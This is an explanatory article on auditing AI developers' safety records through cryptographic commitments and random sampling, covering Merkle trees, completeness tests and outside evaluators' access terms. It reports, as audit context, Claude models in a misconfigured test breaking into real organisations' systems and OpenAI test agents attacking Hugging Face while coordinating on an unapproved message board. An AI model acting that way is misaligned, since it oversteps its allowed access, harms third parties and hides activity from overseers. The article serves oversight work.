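# Random sampling audits of cryptographically committed AI safety records

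## What a sampling audit of committed safety records is

In a sampling audit of committed safety records, an outside auditor checks an AI developer's internal safety files without reading all of them. The developer first publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the complete files, which fixes their contents without revealing them. A random draw then selects a small number of records. The developer hands these over, and the auditor checks that they match the fingerprint and reads them for breaches of the rule being audited. A record is one entry in the safety files, such as the log of an evaluation run, an approval to release a model, a granted exception, or an incident report.

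Accountants supplied one half of the method, the sample, and cryptographers the other half, the fingerprint. Neither does much good here without the other.

### Files that outsiders cannot read

Developers of the most capable AI models publish summaries of their safety work but keep the underlying files private. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. They also accept that much of the secrecy is legitimate. For example, a full record of a test for dangerous biological knowledge contains the dangerous questions and perhaps the answers. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang (2026), who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, adds that even when a developer invites outside testers, nobody else can confirm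 that the test transcript is complete.

As a compromise, the developer could show the auditor a sample of its records, but a developer that picks its own sample can pick a flattering one. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) observe in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that an auditor who receives such a sample cannot tell whether chance or the developer chose it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 records, 50 of which show a broken rule, and shows the auditor 300. If the developer chooses the 300, it can make sure that all of them are clean. If they are chosen at random, they will all be clean only about 22 percent of the time.

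Letting the auditor pick the records is better, but it gives the developer time to alter them between the request and the handover. Computer logs are ordinary files, and Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) warn in *Accountable Algorithms* that anyone with access can rewrite them to show a sequence of events that never happened. A request for 300 records would catch one or two of the 50 bad ones on average, and the developer could doctor one or two files in an evening. The public would also have to trust that the auditor did not choose records to suit the developer. In a committed audit, the developer therefore locks in all the records first, and then a random process outside both sides' control selects among them.

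### Hashes, commitments and samples

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same string on any computer, but changing one comma produces an entirely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to an unknown file. Someone who recorded a document's hash in March can therefore check in a fraction of a second whether the document they are shown in June is the same one.

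A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that the data's owner can reveal them later but not change them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs, using the example of an insurance company that has its pricing model certified and must not swap in a different model afterwards. The commitment is *hiding* if it leaks nothing about the data. It is *binding* if no feasible amount of computing would let the company open it to two different models.

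A hash alone binds the developer to a record but doesn't hide the record's contents well. If a record says only "approved" or "not approved" for a known model and date, an outsider can hash both versions and see which matches the published hash. So the developer mixes a secret random value, called a salt, into each record before hashing it. The developer can then combine thousands of these hashes into a single value, called a Merkle root, using a tree of further hashes.

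Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope that a third party holds. The comparison is good, but a commitment is easier for the developer because it doesn't have to be locked up or guarded. The developer can print it in a newspaper, which also gives it a reliable date, and anyone can keep a copy.

Audit sampling means examining some of the items in a population to draw a conclusion about all of them. If every item had a known chance of selection, the auditor can calculate how likely the sample was to reveal a problem of a given size. The auditor can't do this for a sample chosen by hand, however large it is.

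### The audit in six steps

In an invented example, a developer produces N = 10,000 safety records in a quarter. Only forty of them are release approvals, but these are especially important because each one allowed a model to be released. The auditor will open m = 300 records.

1. Agree the population. Developer and auditor settle in writing which entries count as records, from which systems and over what period. The population is the complete list that results, and N is its size. Without this agreement the developer could keep an awkward evaluation in some folder outside the list, where no draw would ever reach it.

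2. Commit. The developer salts and hashes each of the 10,000 records, combines the hashes into one value and publishes that value together with N. From then on it cannot edit a record, slip in a new one or quietly drop an old one without a mismatch. This closes the gap between request and handover.

3. Draw. After publication, a random value that neither side could have foreseen determines the 300 records. A randomness beacon can supply it: a public service that emits, on a schedule, random values that nobody can predict and anyone can check. The step rules out a flattering choice by the developer and a friendly one by the auditor. It needs a companion rule that allows one commitment and one draw per quarter. Otherwise the developer could make many commitments or draws and keep the one whose sample looked best, which is called re-drawing (cryptographers say grinding).

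4. Open. The developer hands over the 300 records with their salts and with proof that each belongs to the published commitment. The auditor recomputes the hashes, and any substitute fails the check. The other 9,700 records stay closed. A record that the developer cannot produce counts as bad, since losing the file would otherwise be the cheapest defence. Kroll and colleagues cite a parallel in US federal procedure, where a court may presume that electronic evidence a party deliberately lost was unfavourable to that party.

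5. Review. Somebody competent reads the 300 records against the rule. Did the evaluation come before the approval? Did a person with the authority to sign actually sign? Hashes are no help with such questions, because a perfectly preserved record may be a perfectly preserved record of a breach.

6. Act. Developer and auditor have agreed, before the draw, what a bad record leads to: more openings, a correction, a report to a regulator. If they leave this until afterwards, the developer can explain away each finding as it comes.

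Let k be the number of bad records in the population. A record is bad if it shows a breach of the audited rule, is false on its face or cannot be produced. The auditor does not know k and runs the audit to learn something about it. The detection probability, P, is the chance that at least one bad record is among the m records that the developer opens. If one of the 10,000 records is bad, P is 300/10,000, or 3 percent. If 50 are bad, P is about 78 percent, and the remaining 22 percent is the chance, given above, that the sample contains none of them.

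Finally, d is review sensitivity, the chance that a reviewer who opens a bad record recognises it as bad. If reviewers catch four bad records in five, d is 0.8, and a single bad record leads to a finding with probability 0.03 × 0.8, or 2.4 percent. Cryptography does not affect d, so a careless reviewer can still miss a bad record in a properly drawn sample.

### Where the idea comes from

Publicly verifiable random selection is older than the worry about AI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, picks ten voting members of its nominations committee at random each year from a pool of volunteers, which numbered about 100 in 2004. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), better known as RFC 3797, describes how to do this so that anyone suspicious can check the selection.

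The organisers publish a numbered list of the volunteers. They also announce the exact algorithm and the sources of randomness, which must be future events, such as the draw of a named government lottery on a named day. Anyone can then hash the winning numbers, treat the result as a large whole number, divide it by the number of volunteers, and add one to the remainder to get the list position of the first person chosen. The second person is chosen the same way, using a new hash and a list that is one name shorter. In Eastlake's worked example, which has 25 invented volunteers, the first person chosen is number 17.

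Some of the document's advice comes from past failures, and it applies to safety records almost unchanged. Organisers must not alter the list after publishing it, even to remove someone ineligible, because one insertion or deletion can change every selection. If the draw lands on an ineligible person, they skip that person. Stock prices are a poor source of randomness because companies merge and exchanges suspend trading. The last source to report should be a strong one, because someone with slight influence over a weak final source could work out which value suited them and push for it. If approved, the IETF's draft revision, *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (June 2023), would replace the 2004 text and give the method the status of best current practice.

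Everything on Eastlake's list is public, though, so the scheme does not need commitments. The computer scientist Ed Felten added secrecy in an example about airport security, which Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) retold. The US Transportation Security Administration picks a random value each morning and commits to it before the checkpoint opens. Travellers cannot predict who will face extra screening. At the end of the day, the public can open the commitment and verify that officers did not pick people because they disliked their looks.

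Felten also co-wrote *Accountable Algorithms*, which turned this into a general method for overseeing automated decisions. An agency commits to its decision rule, the data it used and the outcome. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that applying the rule to the data yields the outcome without revealing anything else about the hidden information. The paper's main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, which the US State Department uses to allot a limited number of visas.

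If a program makes random choices, an official could rerun it until it produced a welcome result. A computer can try millions of results in minutes, compared with a handful of draws an hour from a lottery drum. Kroll and colleagues propose deriving every random choice from one recorded starting value, the seed, which the official does not control. The seed could come from dice thrown in public or from the randomness beacon that NIST operates. They note that some people distrust the beacon because of revelations about the National Security Agency's influence on NIST's standards, and they suggest mixing several sources.

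An audit of safety records uses the same parts differently. In the visa lottery, chance is part of the decision being checked, whereas in the audit it determines which records the auditor reads. *Accountable Algorithms* has the agency prove something about every decision, while the sampling auditor opens and reads only a few records. This gives up coverage, but the rule being checked no longer has to be one that a program can evaluate. For example, "The risk committee considered the evaluation results before approving release" would be very hard to state as a mathematical relation, but a person can check it against minutes.

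Machine learning researchers adopted the same pattern to check data and training, usually calling it commit-then-sample. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) trace it back at least to VeriML, a 2021 system in which a company commits to the steps of a training run and then proves that a random selection of them was correct. Several protocols followed in 2026. In *OVIG*, a provider posts commitments to its training run on a blockchain, and a committee then verifies randomly drawn stretches of the run. In ReplayAudit, the auditor recomputes randomly chosen stretches of a fine-tuning run. NoCherry, by Karamuk and colleagues, uses a public beacon to select items from private datasets such as secret test questions.

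These designs can't check safety records as fully as they check training. A training step is a computation, so an auditor with the right inputs can rerun it and compare the numbers, but nobody can rerun an approval meeting.

### Authentic records and true records

A commitment fixes what the developer wrote, so recomputing the hash establishes whether a record is authentic, meaning that it is bit for bit the one the developer committed to. It doesn't establish whether the record is true, meaning that the things it reports took place.

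Researchers who build such systems make the same distinction about their own logs. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a training log in which hashes link each entry to the one before, and which an auditor can also replay. Together, the two checks establish that nobody altered the stored record and that it can be regenerated, but not that the training procedure named in the record produced it. Xia and colleagues similarly say that sealing the figures a training provider reports prevents later edits but does not ensure that the provider reported them honestly.

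A record can also be false without anyone lying. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, describes evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner. The prompt described the environment to Anthropic's model, Claude, as a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and three Claude models used the connection to get into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents date from April 2026. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review its own transcripts.

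If Anthropic had committed to that prompt in April and opened it in August, every hash would have matched, and the statement about internet access would still have been wrong. An auditor who saw only the prompt would probably have passed it, while one who had the full transcript might have caught the error, since Anthropic itself went back to the transcripts. So d depends a good deal on what each record contains, and an audit of one-page summaries is much weaker than an audit of complete logs.

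A commitment does make it somewhat riskier for a developer to falsify records deliberately. The developer has to write a false record before committing to it, without knowing whether the audit will sample that record or what later events might contradict it, and cannot revise it afterwards. If an incident six months later shows that an evaluation never took place, the dated false record of it will still exist.

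### Adoption as of December 2026

So far as public sources show, no frontier developer published a commitment over its safety evaluation and approval records as of 6 December 2026.

The closest existing practice is Anthropic's use of hashes to commit to reports of software flaws. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April announcement of a programme that uses an AI model to find vulnerabilities in widely used software, Anthropic published hashes of the details of many unfixed flaws and promised to reveal the specifics once a fix was in place. Its *Disclosure ledger* also lists a hash of each sealed report as soon as an outside security firm has validated the finding. This suggests that a leading developer would have little trouble with the technical part of an audit. Each hash proves that Anthropic held a particular finding on a particular date, but the practice is still far from an audit because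 outsiders have no agreed population to sample from, and the disclosure process, rather than a random draw, triggers each opening.

Law and policy have been moving towards outside checks on AI companies, but have not called for sampling audits of committed records. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Committed records would suit a government body doing this verification, because the company it is checking selects the evidence.

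The federal arrangement is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies' other dated pledges cover internal safety teams, technical controls and board reviews. None mentions committed records or random selection. If the six companies meet the hiring deadline, they will have external auditors before any of them has published a cryptographic commitment to records that the auditors could sample.

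## Agreeing what the auditor may draw from

A random draw is worth little unless the developer must open every record selected. So far as public sources show, no law or contract required a frontier developer to do this in early December 2026. Outsiders have several weaker rights to see internal records, which differ mainly in who chooses the records.

### Who can demand records today

A third-party compliance review comes closest in purpose. Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and the safeguards they will apply as their models grow more capable. In a compliance review, an outsider can use approvals, exceptions and evaluation logs to check whether the developer kept to its framework. But the developer commissions the review and chooses the records unless the contract lets the reviewer pick. Six companies have promised the White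 House that they will hire auditors by the end of December. They too will choose the records unless their contracts say otherwise, because a signed engagement letter does not in itself give an auditor the right to any particular file.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how far the auditor has to take the company's word. AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out materially significant deception, but they judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They want auditors to define their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge. They report that developers can currently have substantial influence over the scope and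 timing of an assessment, under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

The levels describe audits but do not give anyone the right to conduct one. Random openings from a committed list would suit AAL-2, because the auditor checks some of the company's files instead of relying on its assurance that they are in order. They would not be enough for AAL-4, because a deceptive company could keep records off the list.

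In October 2026 Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance.

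Under these terms the auditor, METR, chooses which files to read, so its staff can follow a lead from one file to the next, which a random sample does not allow. But without a fixed list of all the safety records, METR could not calculate its chance of finding a bad one.

An auditor may also be allowed to read much more than it can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such redactions would limit a sampling auditor less, because it can publish the population size, the number of records it opened and the number it found bad without describing any of the records.

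OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside groups that would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains most clearly who decides what they see. For six weeks from early December, staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, may review "select" alignment evaluations, a large number of transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documentation (the argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Public reporting gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests,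 but Transluce can only request evaluations it knows exist.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". The blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description, in which Apollo at first gets "selected" models and "relevant" training data and evaluation results, presumably chosen by OpenAI.

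METR has more freedom at OpenAI than that. According to the same description, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI has limited METR to that run and the agreed access, but within those limits METR sets its own priorities and revises its own searches. A sampling audit works in much the same way, except that the limits would cover a whole quarter's safety records and the developer would have fixed their contents beforehand. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

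Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees with the critics on the facts and writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

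These arrangements are all voluntary, but the European Commission can compel disclosure from providers of general-purpose models. It has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it require providers to hand over the documentation they must keep under the Act, along with any further information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to source code. A provider that supplies incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

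If the Commission asks for "all evaluations of cyber capabilities", the developer searches its own files and in practice decides which ones match. The Commission could avoid this by first requiring a complete index and then requesting randomly chosen entries from it. Neither article mentions sampling, so the Commission would have to argue that the entries it drew were necessary for assessing compliance.

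A contract for a sampling audit has to go further than any of these arrangements and rule out case-by-case refusals, because even a few would make the audit ineffective. Suppose 50 of the invented developer's 10,000 records are bad and the auditor opens 300, which gives a 78 percent chance of finding at least one bad record. If the developer may decline any three of the 300 without giving reasons, it will decline bad ones. The auditor then sees a bad record only if the draw included at least four, and the chance of that is about 6 percent. The contract should therefore list any exceptions by category before the draw, and the auditor should treat a record withheld for any other reason as one the developer could not produce.

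### What counts as one record

The hypothetical developer's 10,000 records are single entries, such as one evaluation run or one approval. The developer could instead have counted release files, each containing all the records for one release. If every record belonged to one of the quarter's 40 releases, it would have 40 files averaging 250 records each.

An auditor who reads a whole file can see whether the evaluation came before the approval. But reading one file takes almost as much effort as reading 300 single records, and if one of the 40 releases was mishandled, there is only a 1 in 40 chance that the auditor's first file is the mishandled one. Sampling single records spreads the same effort over the whole quarter, but the auditor may open an approval and have nothing to compare it with.

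A sensible compromise is to keep the single entry as the sampling unit but require the developer to also open the evaluations behind any approval that is drawn. This adds little to the audit, because a draw of 300 entries from 10,000 will include on average only 1.2 of the 40 approvals.

The developer and auditor need to agree on what counts as one record before counting them. Otherwise, the developer could log each run as ten entries, which would raise N to 100,000 and reduce the chance of opening one particular bad record from 3 percent to 0.3 percent without any change in the company's conduct. An evaluation stopped after ten minutes should count, because stopping early is an easy way to avoid a bad result. Refused approvals should count as well as granted ones. The agreement can include every saved draft or only the signed version, as long as the developer can't decide which afterwards.

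### Period, cut-off and late entries

The agreement also needs a rule for assigning each record to a quarter. The safest choice is the date the event began, because the developer can delay finishing the event or filing the record. An evaluation that runs from 29 September to 3 October would then belong to the third quarter.

The cut-off is the date the list closes and the developer commits to it. If the quarter ends on 30 September, a cut-off on 14 October gives staff two weeks to finish their paperwork, but also time to alter or leave out unfavourable records, so a shorter gap is better. The developer lists an evaluation still running on 14 October as unfinished and puts its result in the next quarter's list, with a reference to the earlier entry.

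Some records will be late for good reasons. In late July, for example, Anthropic discovered incidents that had begun in April, which would have been too late for a second-quarter list that closed in mid-July. The developer enters such a record in the next list, with the date of the event, the date of discovery and the reason for the delay. The auditor should count these late entries every quarter. Five would be unremarkable, but if there were 200, most of them failed evaluations, the auditor should ask for an explanation before opening any of them.

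METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for fixed periods. It covered 16 February to 16 March for all four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). A common period prevents any one company from offering its quietest month, but it can also delay the audit of a serious event by weeks. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after major releases and serious incidents as well as periodic ones. In a records audit, the auditor could have the right to close the list early, for example on the day after an incident becomes known.

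### Records that were never committed

A record that the developer left off the list has no chance of selection, and a larger sample does not help.

Suppose the developer has 10,050 records, 50 of them bad, and commits only to the 10,000 good ones. Then k is zero for the committed population and so is the detection probability, even if the auditor opens all 10,000. Partial omission also lowers the detection probability. If the developer left 40 of the 50 bad records off a list of 10,000, ten would remain, and a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 26 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent if all 50 were on the list. Checking the hashes would not reveal the omission in either case, because every committed record would still match.

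Accidental gaps do less damage than deliberate ones. If a faulty disk destroys 5 percent of the records at random, the rest still give a fair picture of the whole, but a deliberate gap of the same size could contain every bad record the company has. An auditor can't tell from the gap itself whether it was accidental, so the auditor has to test separately whether the list is complete.

### Testing whether the list is complete

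Numbering is the easiest test. The logging system gives each record the next number in an unbroken series when the event begins, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Deleting a record later leaves a gap. If a quarter's numbers run from 70,001 to 80,003 and the list has 10,000 entries, three are missing. Deleting records at the end of the series leaves no gap, so the auditor also checks that the next quarter starts at 80,004. Numbering can't reveal an evaluation that somebody ran on a machine outside the logging system, because that evaluation never received a number.

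To find missing records, the auditor compares the committed list with lists that exist for other reasons. Releases are the easiest to check because they are mostly public. If customers could use 41 new models during the quarter and the list has 40 approvals, either the company released a model without approval or an approval is missing. Computing jobs take more work to check but cover far more. Testing a large model uses expensive processors. The software that allots them keeps its own log, and if the company rents them, the cloud provider sends a bill. The company's electronic signature system will also have a list of what managers signed and when, which the auditor can compare with the approvals and exceptions.

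The value of such a comparison depends on who keeps the other list. A cloud provider's invoice is a much better check on the safety team's records than a log the team can edit. A developer could also label a test for dangerous capabilities as "research", so the auditor should inspect some of the jobs labeled as unrelated to safety.

Financial auditors have long run such checks in two directions. To learn whether recorded sales took place, they start from the ledger and look for the delivery notes. They work from the delivery notes back to the ledger when they want to know whether it is complete. An auditor of safety records can check completeness in the same way, by drawing 100 computing jobs at random and asking for the record of each. If 3 percent of all jobs had no record, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that all 100 drawn had one. The auditor must draw the jobs after the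 developer has committed to its records, since otherwise the developer could write the missing records only for those 100 jobs.

Staff can provide leads that no log contains. An engineer who remembers a worrying test in August, or a chat message about it, gives the auditor something specific to look for. Von Arx argues for interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI's restrictions on contact with staff therefore matter more for completeness than for almost anything else. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

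Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A committed list would sometimes provide that independent evidence. If an employee describes a test that is missing from the list, the auditor can report the gap after confirming from computing logs that the test took place.

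Election auditors use a separate audit to check that the ballots are complete. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Stark and Wagner, 2012) distinguishes this compliance audit from a risk-limiting audit, in which officials examine a random sample of paper ballots and continue to a full hand count unless the sample gives strong evidence that the announced winner really won. The sample is convincing only if it is drawn from all the ballots that voters cast and no others. In the compliance audit, officials therefore compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, and check the seals and custody records. If they cannot establish that the ballots are complete and intact, no sample of them can confirm the result.

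An election compliance audit checks whether the evidence is fit to sample, while a third-party compliance review of an AI developer checks whether the company obeyed its own rules. Despite the confusing name, it is worth copying the election practice of separating this check from the sampling itself. An auditor of safety records who reports "no bad records among 300" should state alongside that result which completeness tests the list of records passed. If the list failed them, the auditor has learned about the records on it but very little about the company.

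### How METR checked its transcripts at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 used several of these ideas, but without cryptographic commitment. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of where the evidence came from.

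OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and gave a reason for each date. METR had no mandate to confirm OpenAI's reason for the start date. Related events before and after the period were out of scope. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it asked OpenAI for data, which OpenAI supplied.

On the first two visits, METR worked mainly from about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning. During the second visit, OpenAI said it had assembled them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. Such a search is a reasonable way to find attackers, but it tends to miss agents that used the board for something else, so the results are a poor basis for estimating how common attacking was. METR pointed out the set's limits in a draft report, and OpenAI invited it back in mid-August to examine a larger set.

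The new set came from a much simpler search. OpenAI took the test runs of two models between 7 and 13 July and shared all 1,196 transcripts that contained the message board's location. The two sets together held about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 180 must have been in both. The first search had therefore found only about 15 percent of the transcripts that the second found. The second search missed about 100 that the first had caught, perhaps because they never mentioned the board or fell outside the dates.

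METR then used the board to estimate how much activity was still missing from its transcripts. It had a copy of the board's contents, including about 63,000 messages that were not files. It drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because most of the transcripts lacked some of their agent's activity, METR estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

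This is the delivery-note test, and 100 messages are enough to support a conclusion of that size. If agents outside the dataset had written 5 percent of the messages, there would be only about a 0.6 percent chance that a random sample of 100 included none of theirs. But this result is about messages, and METR could have missed a larger share of the agents. An agent that read the board without posting left no messages to trace, and one that posted five messages had less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in the sample.

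The agents also had other channels. OpenAI estimated that at least 95 percent of their unsanctioned communication through the software system hosting this board took place on the board itself. METR thought the figure was consistent with its own understanding but did not investigate it carefully. The board and the transcripts came from separate systems, but OpenAI owned both systems and supplied the evidence from each.

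OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no evidence that it had. But OpenAI was the company under investigation, and METR could test its statement only by looking for signs of redaction.

OpenAI could have committed every night in July to the transcripts of all its test runs, which involved tens of thousands of agents. METR could then have recomputed the hashes and confirmed that nobody had altered or shortened a transcript since the night of its commitment. METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation only on 29 July, sixteen days after the period ended, so a commitment made that day could not have ruled out changes in between.

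METR would also have known on its first day how many transcripts existed, and that 285 was a small part of them. With a right to random openings, it could have tested OpenAI's searches by drawing from the runs they had left out. If 1 percent of those runs had involved the message board, 300 random openings would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Random openings could also have found agents that read the board but never posted, which message tracing could not do.

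METR would still have needed the tracing, though. Anything the logging system had lost by midnight would also have been missing from the committed transcripts, and their hashes would still have matched. METR knew its transcripts had gaps because it could compare them with the message board, and a commitment to the transcripts alone would not have revealed the gaps.

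## Committing to the records without revealing them

Once the developer and auditor have agreed on the list, the developer has to commit to it publicly without revealing its contents. A Merkle tree does this with a single 32-byte value, however long the list is. An example with eight records shows how it works.

### Building the tree

The developer first converts each record to bytes. Two programs may encode the same approval form differently, for example by putting the date in a different place or writing 0.50 instead of 0.5. The form would then fail the hash check even though its content was unchanged, so the developer and auditor agree on one encoding beforehand. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for recording decisions about AI systems' actions, uses a strict version of JSON, a common text format for structured data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026)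 uses a binary format called CBOR because JSON leaves room for differences in decimal numbers, field order and Unicode characters.

Loose encoding can also help a dishonest developer. Suppose a JSON record contains the field "result" twice, once with "pass" and once with "fail". Some programs read the first value and others the last, so the developer could present the same committed record as a pass or a fail. Abak's protocol rejects records with repeated field names before any other processing.

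The developer then draws a fresh random salt for each record and hashes three things joined end to end: a tag, the salt and the encoded record. The result is the record's leaf. If H is the hash function SHA-256 and ‖ means joining, the fifth leaf is

L5 = H(0 ‖ salt 5 ‖ record 5).

Next, the developer hashes the leaves in pairs, using a different tag, so that A = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2). It hashes the four results in pairs the same way, and then the remaining two together. The final hash is the Merkle root, which the developer publishes.

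```
                  Root
             /            \
           E                F
         /   \            /   \
       A       B        C       D
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    L1  L2  L3  L4   L5  L6  L7  L8
```

The tree is unsafe unless leaves and inner nodes have different tags. If they had the same tag, or none, the developer could pass off L1 as a salt and L2 as a 32-byte record, because hashing them together gives A. The same root would then match both a list of eight real records and a list of four meaningless ones. *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs of website security certificates, prevents this by putting the byte 0x00 in front of every leaf and 0x01 in front of every inner node.

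Most lists can't be halved evenly all the way down. Agent Flight Recorder handles this by repeating the last leaf. In a sampling audit, this would put N in doubt, because a list of seven records would have the same root as a list of eight made by repeating the seventh. RFC 9162 avoids repeating leaves by splitting the list at the largest power of two below its length, so 10,000 records become blocks of 8,192 and 1,808.

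### Opening record 5

Suppose the draw selects record 5. The developer gives the auditor the record, its salt and the hashes L6, D and E. These three hashes are the siblings of the values on the path from L5 to the root, and together they form the inclusion proof. The auditor then takes four steps.

1. Hash the tag, salt and record to get L5.
2. Hash L5 with L6 to get C.
3. Hash C with D to get F.
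4. Hash E with F, and compare the result with the published root.

If the two match, record 5 was in the committed list. To pass off a different record, the developer would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash somewhere along the path, and nobody knows how to find such a pair.

The auditor also has to check the record's position, because the draw selects positions. Counting from zero, record 5 is number 4, which is 100 in binary. The auditor reads the digits from right to left, placing the value on the path to the left of its sibling for a 0 and to the right for a 1. So L5 goes left of L6, C left of D, and F right of E. If the developer tried to open record 6 as record 5, the auditor would join the hashes in the wrong order and get a different root. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for trading private data, ties records to their positions more directly by hashing the position number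 into each leaf.

### Scaling up to 10,000 records

For a list of length N, the proof contains at most log₂ N hashes, rounded up, so doubling the list adds only one hash. For N = 10,000, that is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes per opening. The proofs for all 300 openings would take up about 134 kilobytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

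The developer has to store more than the auditor, but still very little. Its 10,000 32-byte salts take up 320 kilobytes, and the complete tree takes up another 640. The computation is also quick. On a laptop, the NoCherry program by Karamuk and colleagues salted and committed 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds. Hashing the files was slower, at 400 megabytes a second, so 10,000 transcripts of one megabyte each would take about 25 seconds.

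NoCherry publishes all the salted hashes in a flat signed list instead of building a tree. The list takes about 67 bytes per item, presumably because NoCherry writes each hash as 64 characters plus punctuation. For the invented developer, the file would be 670 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for a tree's root. Each opening is 291 bytes plus the data, which is smaller than with a tree because the auditor already has every hash and needs no sibling hashes.

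A flat list also helps an audit because anyone can count its entries. A root fixes the list but doesn't show how long it is, so the developer has to state N separately. If the developer understated N, the records past the stated end could never be drawn. The auditor can rule this out by asking for all 10,000 leaf hashes in confidence, a file of 320 kilobytes, and rebuilding the root from them.

At this size either method works, and the flat list is simpler. The tree is better for millions of records, or when the developer wants to publish the commitment somewhere with little space, such as a newspaper notice. Karamuk and colleagues call the size of the list their main obstacle to scaling and plan a version that uses a tree.

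### Why every record needs its own salt

Without salts, the guessing attack on short records would work on the tree too, because each opening includes hashes of records that nobody has opened. In the example above, the auditor receives L6 along with record 5. If record 6 contains only the word "approved" or "refused", the auditor could find out which by hashing both words and comparing the results with L6. The leak would be worse with a flat list, because anyone could try the same attack on every record.

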